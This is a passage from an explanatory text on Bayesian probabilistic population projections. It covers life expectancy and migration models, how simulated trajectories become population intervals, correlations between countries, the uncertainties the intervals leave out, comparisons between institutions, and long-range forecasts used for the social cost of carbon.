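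The method assumes that the UN's estimates are right on average, even if individual figures are wrong. If the estimates are too low for a whole region, the estimated biases of the surveys will be wrong by the same amount, and the model can't correct for it. Liu and Raftery left out China for a related reason. Under the one-child policy, many families hid births from the authorities, so the official sources were all too low, and comparing them would not have revealed the error.

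## Bayesian models of life expectancy and migration

Fertility declines tend to follow the same course in different countries, so BayesTFR can use one country's history to forecast fertility in another. Gains in life expectancy also tend to follow a common course, and a closely related model forecasts them. Migration does not, and until 2024 the UN projected it without probabilities.

### Gains that speed up and then slow down

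Life expectancy rises slowly where it is very low, fastest in the middle of the range, and slowly again where it is high. The later slowdown happens mostly because the deaths being prevented are at older ages, so preventing each one adds fewer years of life. If 1 per cent of all newborns live to 70 instead of dying at birth, life expectancy rises by 0.7 years. If 1 per cent live to 80 instead of dying at 70, it rises by only 0.1 years. Countries make their largest gains while bringing childhood infections under control. Later gains have to come from reducing deaths from heart disease, cancer and other illnesses of old age.

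Raftery, Chunn and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Projections of Life Expectancy for All Countries*, kept the shape of the UN's preset curves but estimated a separate one for each country, and added a random error:

life expectancy next period = life expectancy now + g(life expectancy now) + error

The expected gain over five years, g, is again a double logistic function. If x is the current life expectancy,

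```
g(x) = k / [1 + exp(−(4.4 / Δ2) × (x − Δ1 − Δ2/2))]
     + (z − k) / [1 + exp(−(4.4 / Δ4) × (x − Δ1 − Δ2 − Δ3 − Δ4/2))]
```

Here k is roughly the largest gain, and the four Δs set the levels of life expectancy at which gains speed up and slow down. The expected fall in fertility shrinks to zero at the end of the transition, but the expected gain in life expectancy levels off at z, so life expectancy keeps rising by about z years every five years. The UN's old medium-pace curve for men had k = 2.93 and z = 0.40, with Δs of 15.77, 40.97, 0.21 and 19.82. It gives these gains:

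| Male life expectancy now | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain in five years | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Each country has its own six parameters, drawn from world distributions as in the fertility model. Raftery and colleagues estimated them using records of men in 158 countries from 1950 to 2005. They modelled life expectancy directly because the Lee-Carter model needs death rates by age for at least three dates, which many developing countries lack. Only 39 per cent of the countries and areas in the UN's database had death registration good enough to measure those rates accurately.

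The size of the model's error depends on the level of life expectancy. Raftery and colleagues first fitted the model with the same error standard deviation at every level, and found that actual gains were much more scattered where life expectancy was low. They then let the standard deviation vary with life expectancy along a smooth curve fitted to that scatter. A country that starts with low life expectancy therefore has a wide interval, both because its future pace of gains is uncertain and because its errors are large.

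| Male life expectancy | 2005–2010 | Median 2045–2050 | 80% interval | Median 2095–2100 | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madagascar | 58.5 | 71.4 | 65.5–77.8 | 80.4 | 72.6–88.5 |
| Latvia | 67.3 | 73.2 | 68.6–76.8 | 80.0 | 72.7–86.3 |
| Japan | 79.0 | 86.4 | 84.1–88.4 | 95.2 | 90.3–99.2 |

Latvian men lost 3.8 years of life expectancy between 1985–1990 and 1990–1995, around the collapse of the Soviet Union. The lower end of their interval for 2045–2050 is only 1.3 years above the starting level, so four decades of near-stagnation are quite possible under the model.

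These intervals are much narrower than those IIASA had obtained from experts. For men in South Asia, the two medians were similar, but by the end of the century IIASA's 80 per cent interval extended about 17 years either side of the centre, compared with 4.7 years for the Bayesian model.

### The limit on long-run gains

Most parameters in the model have vague priors, so the data largely determine them. The exception is z, which Raftery and colleagues required to lie between 0 and 1.15 years per five-year period, both for the world average and for every country.

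The upper limit comes from a 2002 study by Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel. They took the highest life expectancy recorded in any country for each year since the mid-nineteenth century. These records lie almost on a straight line, which for men rises by 1.11 years every five years. The upper end of a 99.9 per cent confidence interval for this slope is 1.15. A country that is catching up can gain faster than the record rises for decades, but not for ever, because it would eventually hold the record itself.

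The limit has most effect at long horizons because z affects every period, like the drift in the Lee-Carter model. If the standard deviation of a country's z is 0.15 years and that of the random error in each period is 0.5 years, uncertainty about z accounts for 8 per cent of the variance in life expectancy after one period and 62 per cent after 18 periods, the distance from 2005–2010 to 2095–2100.

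The limit therefore largely determines how high the interval reaches in 2100. A gain of 1.15 years in each of 18 periods would take Japanese men from 79.0 to 99.7 years, and the upper end of their 80 per cent interval is 99.2 years. If the model allowed a long-run gain of 1.5 years, some trajectories would end more than six years higher. The lower limit of zero excludes long-run decline.

Within these limits, the data had some influence, and the average estimate of z was 0.84, well below the slope of the record line. Others had also found that line too steep as a guide to the future. The demographer John Bongaarts estimated that reducing deaths from ageing alone had added an average of 0.75 years to life expectancy per five-year period in countries with low mortality.

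The UN has since greatly lowered the limit. Its 2024 edition applies the model to women, in yearly steps, and limits z to 0.1326 years per year, or 0.66 per five-year period. The UN says it based the new limit on the oldest ages at death. In countries such as Sweden and Norway, the age of the oldest woman to die has risen by about 1.25 years per decade since around 1970, and the average length of life cannot rise faster than the maximum age at death indefinitely. The UN chose 0.1326 because it makes the median long-run gain about 0.125 years per year, the same pace as the maximum.

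This choice makes the upper half of the distribution of z very narrow. Half of all values of z lie between 0.125 and 0.1326, and the difference between those two gains adds up to only 0.6 years of life expectancy from 2023 to 2100. Almost all the remaining chance of a very high life expectancy in 2100 must come from random errors and from gains made before the long-run pace sets in.

The argument from the oldest deaths is also weaker over 77 years than over the very long run. Suppose the oldest woman to die in a typical year is 20 years older than the average age at death. If the average rose 0.1 years per year faster than the maximum, it would take 200 years to catch up. So faster gains up to 2100 are possible, and the UN's upper bounds may be too low. That would be expensive for pension systems. Raftery and colleagues cite a 2009 American study that estimated official forecasts of US life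 expectancy might be about three years too low for men and eight for women, at a cost of 3 to 8 trillion dollars to public pensions and health care for the old.

### Where analysts overrule the model

The UN's analysts also adjust the projections for individual countries. In the 2024 edition they judged the model's life expectancies too high for 56 countries and areas, including Brazil, Nigeria and Türkiye, and too low for 24, including Japan, the Netherlands and Pakistan. For these 80 places, about a third of the total, they used the best performers in each region to set extra limits on the parameters that govern future gains. For Japanese women, z must lie between 0.0885 and 0.1326, a range that changes life expectancy in 2100 by only 3.4 years.

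One purpose of the adjustments is to prevent countries that lag behind today from leading by 2100. Such reversals may be rarer in the model than in history. Raftery and colleagues found that one country overtook the other in 34 per cent of pairs between 1950 and 2005, while their model gave 24 per cent for the next 55 years. South Korean women ranked 29th in life expectancy among industrialised countries in 1985 and were close to the top 25 years later. The analysts may well be right about particular countries, but the extra limits narrow the intervals on the basis of their judgement.

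### Men's life expectancy and the gap between the sexes

Men's and women's life expectancies rise and fall together, so simulating them separately would produce too many futures in which men outlive women. Suppose the median for men in some future year is five years below that for women, and each has a standard deviation of four years. If the computer drew the two independently, men would outlive women in about 19 per cent of the simulated futures.

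The UN therefore simulates life expectancy for women, simulates the gap between the sexes, and subtracts. Raftery and colleagues gave the equation for the gap in their 2014 paper on the UN's method:

gap next = β0 + β1 × (women's life expectancy in 1950–1955) + β2 × (gap now) + β3 × (women's life expectancy now) + β4 × (years by which it exceeds 75) + error

The β4 term lets the relationship change direction when women's life expectancy reaches 75. The gap tends to widen as women's life expectancy rises to that level and to narrow beyond it, as it has in almost all rich countries. The equation applies up to the highest life expectancy observed, about 86 years. Above that, where there are no data, the UN now assumes that the gap stays constant apart from random errors.

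The gap between female and male life expectancy is steady in most periods but occasionally jumps, because wars kill far more men than women. A normal distribution fits such data badly, because a standard deviation small enough for ordinary errors makes large ones almost impossible. Raftery and colleagues used a *t* distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails. With their estimated scale of 0.26 years, the chance of an error of more than one year in a five-year period is about 6 per cent. With a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.26 years, it would be about 1 in 10,000.

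With such heavy tails, a few simulated gaps would be impossibly large, so Raftery and colleagues restricted the gap to between 0 and 18 years. The UN now allows −1 to 18, so men can live slightly longer than women in some simulated futures. It also uses three degrees of freedom, which makes the tails a little lighter. The β values are estimated by maximum likelihood without pooling, because there are enough data on the gap.

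### HIV and COVID-19

Raftery, Chunn and colleagues left out countries with generalised HIV epidemics, where deaths among young adults had reversed decades of gains in life expectancy. The UN now includes them with an extended version of the model that accounts for HIV prevalence and how many infected adults receive antiretroviral treatment. In the 2024 edition, it uses this version for the 60 countries and areas where adult prevalence has ever reached 1 per cent among men or women.

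The extension needs a forecast of the epidemic. The UN assumes that prevalence will fall to a tenth of its 2023 level by 2100, a decline of about 3 per cent a year. A country with 10 per cent of adults infected in 2023 would have about 4.5 per cent in 2050. The UN also assumes that treatment coverage will rise to 90 per cent by 2050, or to 95 per cent where it was already above 85. Both assumptions are single paths without probabilities, so the intervals do not allow for a resurgence of the epidemic, for instance after a cut in funding for treatment.

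The UN left the COVID-19 years out when it fitted the model, and assumed that life expectancy in every country would be back on its pre-pandemic path in 2024. This is sensible for the central projection, because the model starts each year's life expectancy from the previous year's level. A two-year drop would therefore lower the whole future path by about two years, although most countries recovered quickly. But leaving out the pandemic also removes the largest recent worldwide shock from the data used to estimate the size of the errors. Since another pandemic is possible, the intervals for single years are probably somewhat too narrow.

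China, Libya, the State of Palestine, Syria and Türkiye had crises in 2023. The UN adjusted their projections for 2024 and 2025 so that life expectancy returned gradually to the model's path.

### An ensemble of 21 models

The UN's intervals are based on the assumption that the double logistic curve correctly describes how life expectancy rises. Kontis, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Future life expectancy in 35 industrialised countries*, used a different Bayesian approach that allows for doubt about the model. They forecast death rates by age up to 2030 with 21 models, which differed in how they treated age, time and year of birth and in how much weight they gave to recent data. They combined the forecasts, giving more weight to models that had done well in the past.

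To set the weights, they held back the last 13 years of data for each country and sex, fitted every model to the earlier years, and forecast those 13 years. A model's bias is the average difference between the observed and forecast life expectancy over that period. Its weight is exp(−|bias|), divided by the sum of exp(−|bias|) over all models so that the weights add up to 1. They then refitted each model to all the data and drew simulated futures from it in proportion to its weight.

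Take three made-up models whose forecasts for 2030 each have a standard deviation of one year.

| Model | Bias (years) | exp(−\|bias\|) | Weight | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.82 | 50% | 86.0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.61 | 37% | 87.0 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.22 | 14% | 84.5 |

The combined forecast has a mean of 86.2 years. Its variance is 1.65, the sum of the average variance within the models (1) and the variance between their central forecasts (0.65). Disagreement between the models accounts for 39 per cent of the variance. The standard deviation is 1.28 years, compared with 1 year for each model alone.

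In the real ensemble, this share averaged 36 per cent for women and 41 per cent for men. Omitting this kind of uncertainty would make the intervals about 20 to 23 per cent too narrow, even only two decades ahead. Raftery and colleagues' model omits it, although their prior for z and their pooling across countries use information that the ensemble does not.

The weighting rule is lenient, giving a model that missed by a year on average 37 per cent of the weight of a perfect one. It also uses only average bias, so a model that was two years too high in the first half of the test and two years too low in the second would count as perfect. All 21 models extrapolate past death rates, so the ensemble does not cover the possibility that something new will break the trend, as Kontis and colleagues acknowledge.

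For South Korean women, the ensemble gave a 57 per cent chance that life expectancy would exceed 90 years in 2030, and a 45 per cent chance that it would be the highest of the 35 countries. It gave a 35 per cent chance that life expectancy would stagnate or fall among Japanese women, who had ranked first for decades. The method covers only 35 countries because it needs reliable yearly data on deaths by age from 1985 onwards, whereas the UN's model covers every country.

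### Why migration is the hardest component

Births and deaths change gradually, but net migration can reverse within a year or two. Rwanda had low and stable migration for decades, then a huge outflow during the genocide of 1994 and a huge inflow when people returned. Governments can also change migration through policy. *Projection and Estimation of International Migration* (Azose, 2016) gives the examples of Germany, which took in nearly two million migrants in 2015, and Japan, where ministers disagreed over whether to relax a strict policy.

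Migration also has no transition that a model can rely on. Between 1955–1960 and 2005–2010, 46 per cent of countries switched from losing migrants to gaining them or the reverse. Denmark and several other European countries that now gain migrants were losing them in the 1950s.

Migration data are also poor. Few countries count the people who leave, so the UN mostly estimates net migration as the population change that births and deaths do not explain. Any error in a census or in the birth and death figures ends up in the migration estimate. A forecast for all countries also has to keep the worldwide sum of net migration at zero.

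The UN used to avoid the problem by making fixed assumptions about migration. In its 2015 edition, it typically held each country's net migration constant until 2050 and then reduced it steadily to zero by 2150. The UN still writes that any long-range assumption about migration is "virtually guaranteed to prove incorrect".

### A hierarchical model of net migration

Azose and Raftery (2015), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Projection of International Migration*, proposed a model with the same form as the Phase III equation for low fertility. If r(t) is a country's net migration rate, in migrants per thousand inhabitants per year, then

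r(t) − μ = φ × (r(t−1) − μ) + error

Here μ is the country's long-run average rate, φ is the share of each deviation that carries over to the next five-year period, and the error is normal with standard deviation σ. Each country has its own μ and σ, which come from world distributions, and its own φ, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Azose and Raftery modelled rates rather than counts because errors in counts grow with population, which would make it hard to compare Iceland with India.

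Suppose a country has a net migration rate of 6 per thousand, with μ = 1, φ = 0.6 and σ = 2. The expected rate is 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 in the next period, then 2.8, then 2.1. The long-run standard deviation is 2/√(1 − 0.6²) = 2.5, so the long-run 80 per cent interval is −2.2 to 4.2, and the country has a 34 per cent chance of losing migrants in any distant period. The model therefore allows countries to switch between gaining and losing migrants. The expected share that will have switched by 2055–2060 is 46 per cent, the same as in the past, while the UN's method at the time projected no switches.

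The simulated migration rates do not automatically balance to zero across countries, so Azose and Raftery convert them to numbers of people and share out the surplus in proportion to population. For example, if the world had three countries with 100, 300 and 600 million people, and the draws were +0.6, +0.3 and −0.7 million migrants, the surplus would be 0.2 million. Subtracting 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12 million leaves +0.58, +0.24 and −0.82 million, which add up to zero. The actual procedure does this separately for each age group and sex. The adjustment is usually small, less than 0.2 per thousand in over 95 per cent of cases.

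Azose and Raftery found that normal errors gave better calibrated migration intervals than a heavy-tailed *t* distribution like the one used for the gap between the sexes, even though migration crises are sudden. Under a *t* distribution, a crisis can count as a rare outlier that barely affects the estimated size of ordinary errors. The resulting 80 and 95 per cent intervals were often far narrower than the range of rates that countries had already experienced. Normal errors are a crude solution, because a single crisis like Rwanda's widens the interval for every future year.

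The effect of pooling is more doubtful for the largest countries. India's net migration has historically stayed below 1 per thousand, but its 95 per cent interval reaches about 3 per thousand either way, because most other countries are more volatile. In a population of 1.4 billion, 3 per thousand is 4.2 million people a year. Azose and Raftery defend the width by arguing that migration rates in large countries have been moving closer to those elsewhere. But if India had an emigration rate that is ordinary for a country of five million, other countries would have to accept an enormous number of migrants.

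The model also treats the errors of different countries as independent, apart from the balancing step. That is unrealistic for pairs such as Mexico and the United States, where one country's outflow is largely the other's inflow. Azose and Raftery's first attempt to include such correlations did not significantly improve the forecasts. In his dissertation, Azose later estimated the correlations in a way that improved the forecasts for whole regions.

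### How much wider the intervals become

Azose, Ševčíková and Raftery (2016), in *Probabilistic Population Projections with Migration Uncertainty*, used these simulated rates in the population projections. Compared with projections that held migration fixed, the prediction intervals for the populations of Northern America and Europe were more than 70 per cent wider, while those for Africa, Asia and the world hardly changed.

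An interval that is 1.7 times as wide has 1.7² = 2.89 times the variance. If errors in migration are independent of the others, migration therefore accounts for about 65 per cent of the variance in Northern America and Europe, more than fertility and mortality together. This is why the earlier intervals for those regions were far too narrow. In Africa, uncertainty about fertility is so large that migration adds little. For the world as a whole, migration cancels out, apart from its small indirect effects on births and deaths. Raftery says in AMES News' *Solving the population projection riddle* (2016) that for quite a few countries migration is "the single biggest source of uncertainty".

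### Migration in the 2024 edition

For its 2024 edition, the first with a probabilistic forecast of net migration, the UN fitted a yearly version of Azose and Raftery's model to data from 1950 to 2023. It balanced the simulated trajectories first among most countries, then among twelve that send or receive many temporary workers, such as India and Qatar, and finally among all countries.

Its analysts intervened often. For 42 countries they replaced the full record with a period they considered more relevant, such as 2000–2021 for Poland. For 28 countries they set a year by which migration would return to normal after a recent surge. They assumed, for example, that two-thirds of the refugees from Ukraine would go home by 2026. They also limited yearly net immigration for six Gulf states, because some trajectories would otherwise have produced impossible growth. The limit for the United Arab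 Emirates was 1,135,000 people.

For 32 countries the analysts rejected the model's long-run median and set their own. Mexico's is a net loss of 0.8 per thousand a year for the rest of the century. The UN then rescales every trajectory by the ratio of the new median to the old, which changes the width of the interval as well as its centre. For example, if the model gives a median of −2 per thousand with an 80 per cent interval of −5 to 1, and an analyst moves the median to −1, the UN halves every trajectory and the interval becomes −2.5 to 0.5. The forecast now implies that migration will be half as volatile, although the analyst only expressed a view about the average. Adding 1 to every trajectory would have moved the median by the same amount and kept the interval six points wide.

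## From simulated rates to population intervals

The models for fertility, life expectancy and migration simulate rates, but planners need numbers of people, so the UN runs an ordinary cohort-component projection on every simulated set of rates and sorts the results.

### One simulated future from start to finish

The computer draws 2,000 trajectories for each country. Each trajectory contains paths up to 2100 for the TFR, women's and men's life expectancy and, since the 2024 edition, net migration.

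Egypt's trajectory 17 and Sudan's trajectory 17 belong to the same simulated world. The computer drew them with the same world distributions and, since 2024, with migration that adds up to zero across all countries. This matters when adding up a regional total.

The cohort-component method needs rates at each age, and *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections* (Ševčíková, Li and colleagues, 2015) describes how to get them. For births, the computer splits the TFR among the mothers' age groups. If the TFR is 2.0 and women aged 25–29 account for 30 per cent of it, their birth rate is 2.0 × 0.30 / 5 = 0.12 births per woman per year. The shares change over time, combining the country's recent trend with a gradual move towards a common world pattern.

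To get death rates, the computer finds the value of the Lee-Carter mortality index k that produces the trajectory's life expectancy. Suppose the target is 80 years, and k = −10 gives 78 while k = −20 gives 82. The computer tries −15, keeps the half of the range that contains the target, and halves again. Ten halvings reduce the range from 10 to about 0.01. The final k gives a death rate for every age.

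The first official version, in 2014, did this for men and women separately, which could produce futures in which women died at higher rates than men at some ages. Ševčíková and colleagues proposed giving both sexes the same pattern of change by age and the same slope for the rise of death rates in extreme old age. They also let the pattern shift once life expectancy passes 80, because further gains then come mostly from lower death rates at old ages.

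The computer uses these rates to run the cohort-component method to the end of the century. It stores each year's population by age and sex, along with births and deaths, and then starts trajectory 18.

### Any quantity gets its own interval

To show how the stored results can be used, the table gives five simulated 50-year futures for the made-up country from the first section, with 100,000, 90,000 and 80,000 women in three age groups. As before, 98 per cent of the youngest group reach the middle group.

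| Future | Daughters per woman, first and second 25 years | Share of the middle group reaching the oldest | Women aged 0–24 / 25–49 / 50–74 after 50 years (thousands) | Total | Women aged 25–49 per woman aged 50–74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8 | 95% | 78.4 / 79.4 / 93.1 | 250.9 | 0.85 |
| B | 1.0, 1.0 | 90% | 98.0 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 274.4 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.8, 0.9 | 97% | 88.2 / 70.6 / 95.1 | 253.8 | 0.74 |
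| D | 1.1, 0.9 | 93% | 88.2 / 97.0 / 91.1 | 276.4 | 1.06 |
| E | 0.9, 1.1 | 96% | 107.8 / 79.4 / 94.1 | 281.3 | 0.84 |

The median total is 274.4 thousand, from future B. The median ratio is 0.85, from future A, which has the smallest population of the five. Future E has the largest population but the second-lowest ratio, because its extra daughters, born in the second half, are still too young to count as workers. The analyst therefore has to calculate each quantity inside every trajectory and sort the results, because no single future is the median or the high one for every quantity.

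This also makes the method flexible. A forecaster needs no new model for the median age or the number of school-age girls, only a formula to apply 2,000 times. In *bayesPop*, Ševčíková and Raftery describe the software that does this for the UN, which includes a small language for writing such formulas.

Two thousand trajectories are enough for the usual intervals. If they are independent draws, the simulated 10th percentile typically lies between the model's true 9.3rd and 10.7th percentiles. Two thousand are too few for rare events, because an outcome with a chance of 1 in 1,000 should appear in only about two trajectories, and in roughly one set of 2,000 out of seven it would not appear at all.

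### Egypt

Raftery and colleagues illustrate the method with Egypt, using data up to 2010. Their 80 per cent interval for the country's population in 2100 is 96 to 184 million, and the median is about 10 per cent above the UN's projection at the time. For fertility, the UN's high and low variants happened to lie close to the ends of the 80 per cent interval.

They were most struck by their result for the potential support ratio, the number of people aged 20–64 for each person aged 65 or over. In Egypt the ratio was 10.7, and the median projection for 2100 is 1.4, with an 80 per cent interval of 1.0 to 2.0. They projected that the ratio in the United States would fall from 4.6 to 1.8. Egypt, then a young country, could have an older population in 2100 than any country had when they wrote.

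A simple pension scheme shows how to read this interval. Suppose that everyone aged 20–64 works, and everyone older receives a pension worth 40 per cent of the average wage. The contribution rate is then 40 per cent divided by the support ratio. At a ratio of 10.7, it is 3.7 per cent of wages. In 2100 it would be 29 per cent at the median, and between 20 and 40 per cent across the interval. The top of that range is twice the bottom, but even the bottom is more than five times the starting rate. An Egyptian minister could therefore be nearly sure that the scheme needs changing long before knowing by how much.

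### Yearly intervals and whole paths

Raftery and colleagues call their intervals "pointwise" because each one applies to a single year. The chance that the population stays inside the 80 per cent band in every year is therefore below 80 per cent, and how far below depends on how closely the errors in different years are related.

With two dates and normal errors, the chance that the population lands inside both 80 per cent intervals is 64 per cent if the errors are independent, 67 per cent if their correlation is 0.5, and 71 per cent if it is 0.8. It reaches 80 per cent only if the errors are perfectly correlated. With eight dates and independent errors, the chance of landing inside all eight intervals is 17 per cent. Population changes slowly, so its errors in neighbouring years are highly correlated and the chance falls much less than this, though it still falls below 80 per cent.

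Forecasters can make a band for the whole path from the stored trajectories by widening the yearly intervals until 80 per cent of the trajectories stay inside them in every year. In the extreme case of eight independent dates, each date would need a 97 per cent interval, about 1.7 times as wide as the 80 per cent interval. A pension fund that must not run out of money in any year needs such a band, but a school planner who only cares about enrolment in 2035 does not.

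The median line is misleading in a similar way. Suppose a population has three equally likely futures, measured in millions at three dates: 12, 10, 8; 10, 12, 10; and 8, 10, 12. The median at every date is 10 million, so the median line is flat, but all three futures reach 12 million at some point. A government that sized its water supply for the highest point on the median line would run short in all three. For the same reason, the median of the peak population is usually higher than the peak of the median population.

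### Why country intervals cannot be added

The ends of intervals can't be added across countries any more than across age groups, and the size of the mistake depends on how closely the errors are related. If two countries' forecasts have errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the error of their total has the standard deviation

√(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose each country's standard deviation is 10, in whatever unit. The table also gives the result for sixteen such countries.

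| Correlation between countries | Error of the total, two countries | Error of the total, sixteen countries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 14.8 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 17.3 | 117 |
| 1 | 20 | 160 |

Adding the countries' intervals assumes perfect correlation, as in the last row, while the first row assumes independence. For two countries, these assumptions give moderately different uncertainty for the total, but for sixteen the difference is a factor of four. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the total for sixteen countries 58 per cent more uncertain than independence would, so a correlation too small to notice between any two countries can matter a great deal for a continent.

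The correct procedure is to add the countries within each trajectory and then sort the totals. *Probabilistic projections of increased heat stress driven by climate change* uses this method for carbon emissions, simulating them in 152 countries and summing them within each trajectory to get the world distribution. The method gives the right answer only if the trajectories contain the right correlations between countries. In the original BayesTFR, countries shared the world distributions, but each country's random errors were independent of its neighbours'.

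### Modelling the correlation between countries

Fosdick and Raftery (2012), in *Regional Probabilistic Fertility Forecasting by Modeling Between-Country Correlations*, found signs that forecast errors are not independent between countries. They fitted BayesTFR to data up to 1990 and forecast average fertility in the UN's 22 regions for the next four five-year periods. The 80 per cent intervals contained only 68 per cent of the outcomes, and the 95 per cent intervals 89 per cent, although the model's intervals for single countries contained about the right share. This would be expected if forecasts for neighbouring countries tend to err in the same direction.

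They assumed that the correlation for each pair of countries depends on a few lasting facts about the pair. They could not measure it directly because no pair had more than eleven forecast errors in common, and many had two or three. From a database that also included distances and shared languages, they picked the three facts that predicted best: whether the countries share a border, whether they had the same colonial ruler after 1945, and whether they are in the same UN region. The correlation is the sum of the following terms.

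| | Both countries' TFR below 5 | At least one at 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Any two countries | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Add if they share a border | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Add if they had the same colonial ruler | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Add if they are in the same region | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Two neighbouring countries in the same region, both with low or moderate fertility, have a correlation of 0.11 + 0.26 + 0.09 = 0.46, compared with 0.11 for two unrelated countries. These values are close to direct measurements from places with long records. An earlier study of 18 European countries found an average correlation of 0.33, and another found 0.4 between Queensland and the rest of Australia.

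Correlations built up pair by pair can contradict one another. If country A's errors closely follow B's, and B's closely follow C's, then A's and C's cannot be unrelated. When the full table of correlations was inconsistent, Fosdick and Raftery replaced it with a nearby consistent one. They kept each country's variance the same, so the intervals for groups of countries change but those for single countries don't.

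With the correlations included, the 80 per cent regional intervals contained 75 per cent of outcomes and the 95 per cent intervals contained 94 per cent. The test slightly overstates the improvement, because Fosdick and Raftery estimated the terms in the table from data up to 2010, which included the test outcomes. With 22 regions and four periods, the rise from 68 to 75 per cent comes from about six more outcomes falling inside the intervals.

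The effect of the correlations on a region depends on how its people are spread among countries. Eastern Africa has 15 countries, none with more than 22 per cent of the region's women. Once all countries have finished their fertility transitions, the variance of its average TFR is 3.03 times as large with the correlations as without them, which makes the interval 1.7 times as wide. In Northern America the variance ratio is only 1.10, because the United States has about 90 per cent of the women and Canada 10 per cent. With independent errors the variance is proportional to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A correlation of 0.46 adds 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.46 = 0.08, which is 10 per cent more.

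These numbers can be compared with the assumption that changed Lutz and colleagues' forecasts so much, a correlation of 0.7 between the fertility of whole regions. Suppose two regions each have ten equally large countries, none sharing a border or a colonial past. Fosdick and Raftery's figures give a correlation of 0.20 between countries in the same region and 0.11 between countries in different regions. Averaging over a region partly cancels the national errors but leaves the shared part, so the two regional averages have a correlation of about 0.4, well above 0.11 but well below 0.7.

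For life expectancy, Raftery and colleagues report little correlation between countries' errors beyond what the shared world distributions already produce.

### What the intervals leave out

These intervals account only for the sources of error that forecasters include in the simulation. In 2014, Raftery and colleagues listed several that they had left out besides migration: the jump-off population, the sex ratio at birth, and the age patterns of fertility and mortality.

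Errors in the jump-off population matter most in the early years of a forecast. Suppose the error in the count has a standard deviation of 3 per cent, and errors in future rates produce a standard deviation of 1 per cent after five years and 15 per cent after fifty. The combined figure after five years is √(3² + 1²) = 3.2 per cent, so an interval that ignores the error in the count is less than a third as wide as it should be. After fifty years the combined figure is 15.3 per cent, and ignoring the error in the count makes little difference. These errors are largest in poor countries with old censuses, but rich countries, including France, make them too.

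The ages at which women give birth matter more with time. With a TFR of 1.5, each generation is about 71 per cent as large as the one before. After 75 years, yearly births have fallen to 36 per cent of their starting level if mothers are 25 on average, because three generations have passed, and to 43 per cent if they are 30. The simulation adds no separate random error to its projection of mothers' ages. The sex ratio at birth has a smaller effect. If there are 110 boys for every 100 girls instead of 105, there are 2.4 per cent fewer girls, and later the same percentage fewer potential mothers.

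The simulations also contain no shock that strikes most countries at once. The models are fitted to data from the years since 1950, which had no world war, and the UN removed the pandemic years from the mortality data.

A less obvious gap is that most probabilistic projections treat fertility, mortality and migration as uncorrelated, according to *Dimensions of global population projections*. If long lives and small families in fact go together, as they might where schooling spreads quickly, the interval for total population is too wide and the one for the support ratio is too narrow. This is for the same reason that the American actuaries' variants gave a narrow range for the total and a wide one for the ratio. The Egyptian interval of 1.0 to 2.0 might have this flaw.

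### Three institutions, three futures

The largest source of uncertainty these intervals omit is the choice of model. A BayesTFR interval shows how fertility may vary if BayesTFR is right, but other competent forecasters use other models. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) compares the three institutions whose world projections are most widely used.

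| Institution | How it projects fertility | World TFR around 2100 | World population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | BayesTFR, with a return to a country's own long-run level after the transition | about 1.8 | 10.2 billion |
| Wittgenstein Centre, Vienna | Panels of experts set long-run levels, with separate projections by education | about 1.7 | 9.9 billion |
| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), Seattle | Statistical models driven by women's schooling, access to contraception, child mortality and population density | 1.59 | not given in the comparison |

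Most of the effect of the gap between a TFR of 1.8 and one of 1.59 comes after 2100. If replacement level is 2.1, a TFR of 1.8 makes each generation 86 per cent as large as the last, and 1.59 makes it 76 per cent as large. After three generations, births would be at 63 per cent of their starting level with a TFR of 1.8 and 43 per cent with 1.59.

The institutions disagree mainly about what happens after the transition. IHME's forecast depends on forecasts of schooling and contraception for the rest of the century, and assumes that fertility will keep responding to them as it has so far. The UN's assumes that low fertility will recover somewhat, but most such recoveries have not lasted. Ciganda and colleagues count 55 countries and territories whose TFR had fallen below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but 32 of those 40 have since dropped back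 below 1.5. Their forecasts, from a neural network trained on the fertility histories of 230 countries and territories, have more populations below 1.5 in 2038 than the UN's, and fewer below 1.3 than IHME's.

One could include this disagreement in an interval, as Kontis and colleagues did with their 21 models of mortality. The three central figures have a standard deviation of 0.09. If each model's own standard deviation were 0.15, the combined one would be 0.17, and the interval would be about 15 per cent wider. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because all three institutions work from much the same data and their models can share a mistake.

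### To 2300

For most uses, a forecast to 2100 is already too long, but the social cost of carbon needs a longer one. This is the money value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, and governments use it to decide whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) explains that the calculation has to run 200 to 300 years ahead because the gas stays in the air so long. Population enters the calculation twice, because a larger population produces more emissions and has more people who suffer from the warming.

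US government analysts had used five scenarios that ended in 2100. They weighted them equally, although their makers had assigned no probabilities, and extended each one by moving its population growth in a straight line to zero in 2300. An expert panel of the US National Academies complained that the analysts had given no reason for the equal weights or this method of extension.

Demographers had already used scenarios to look that far ahead. The UN Population Division's *population to 2300* did so for 228 countries and areas. Population in the distant future is sensitive to fertility. In *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300*, Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov found that the world would have 2.3 to 2.9 billion people by 2200 if every country settled at a TFR of about 1.5, and 33 to 37 billion if every country settled at about 2.5.

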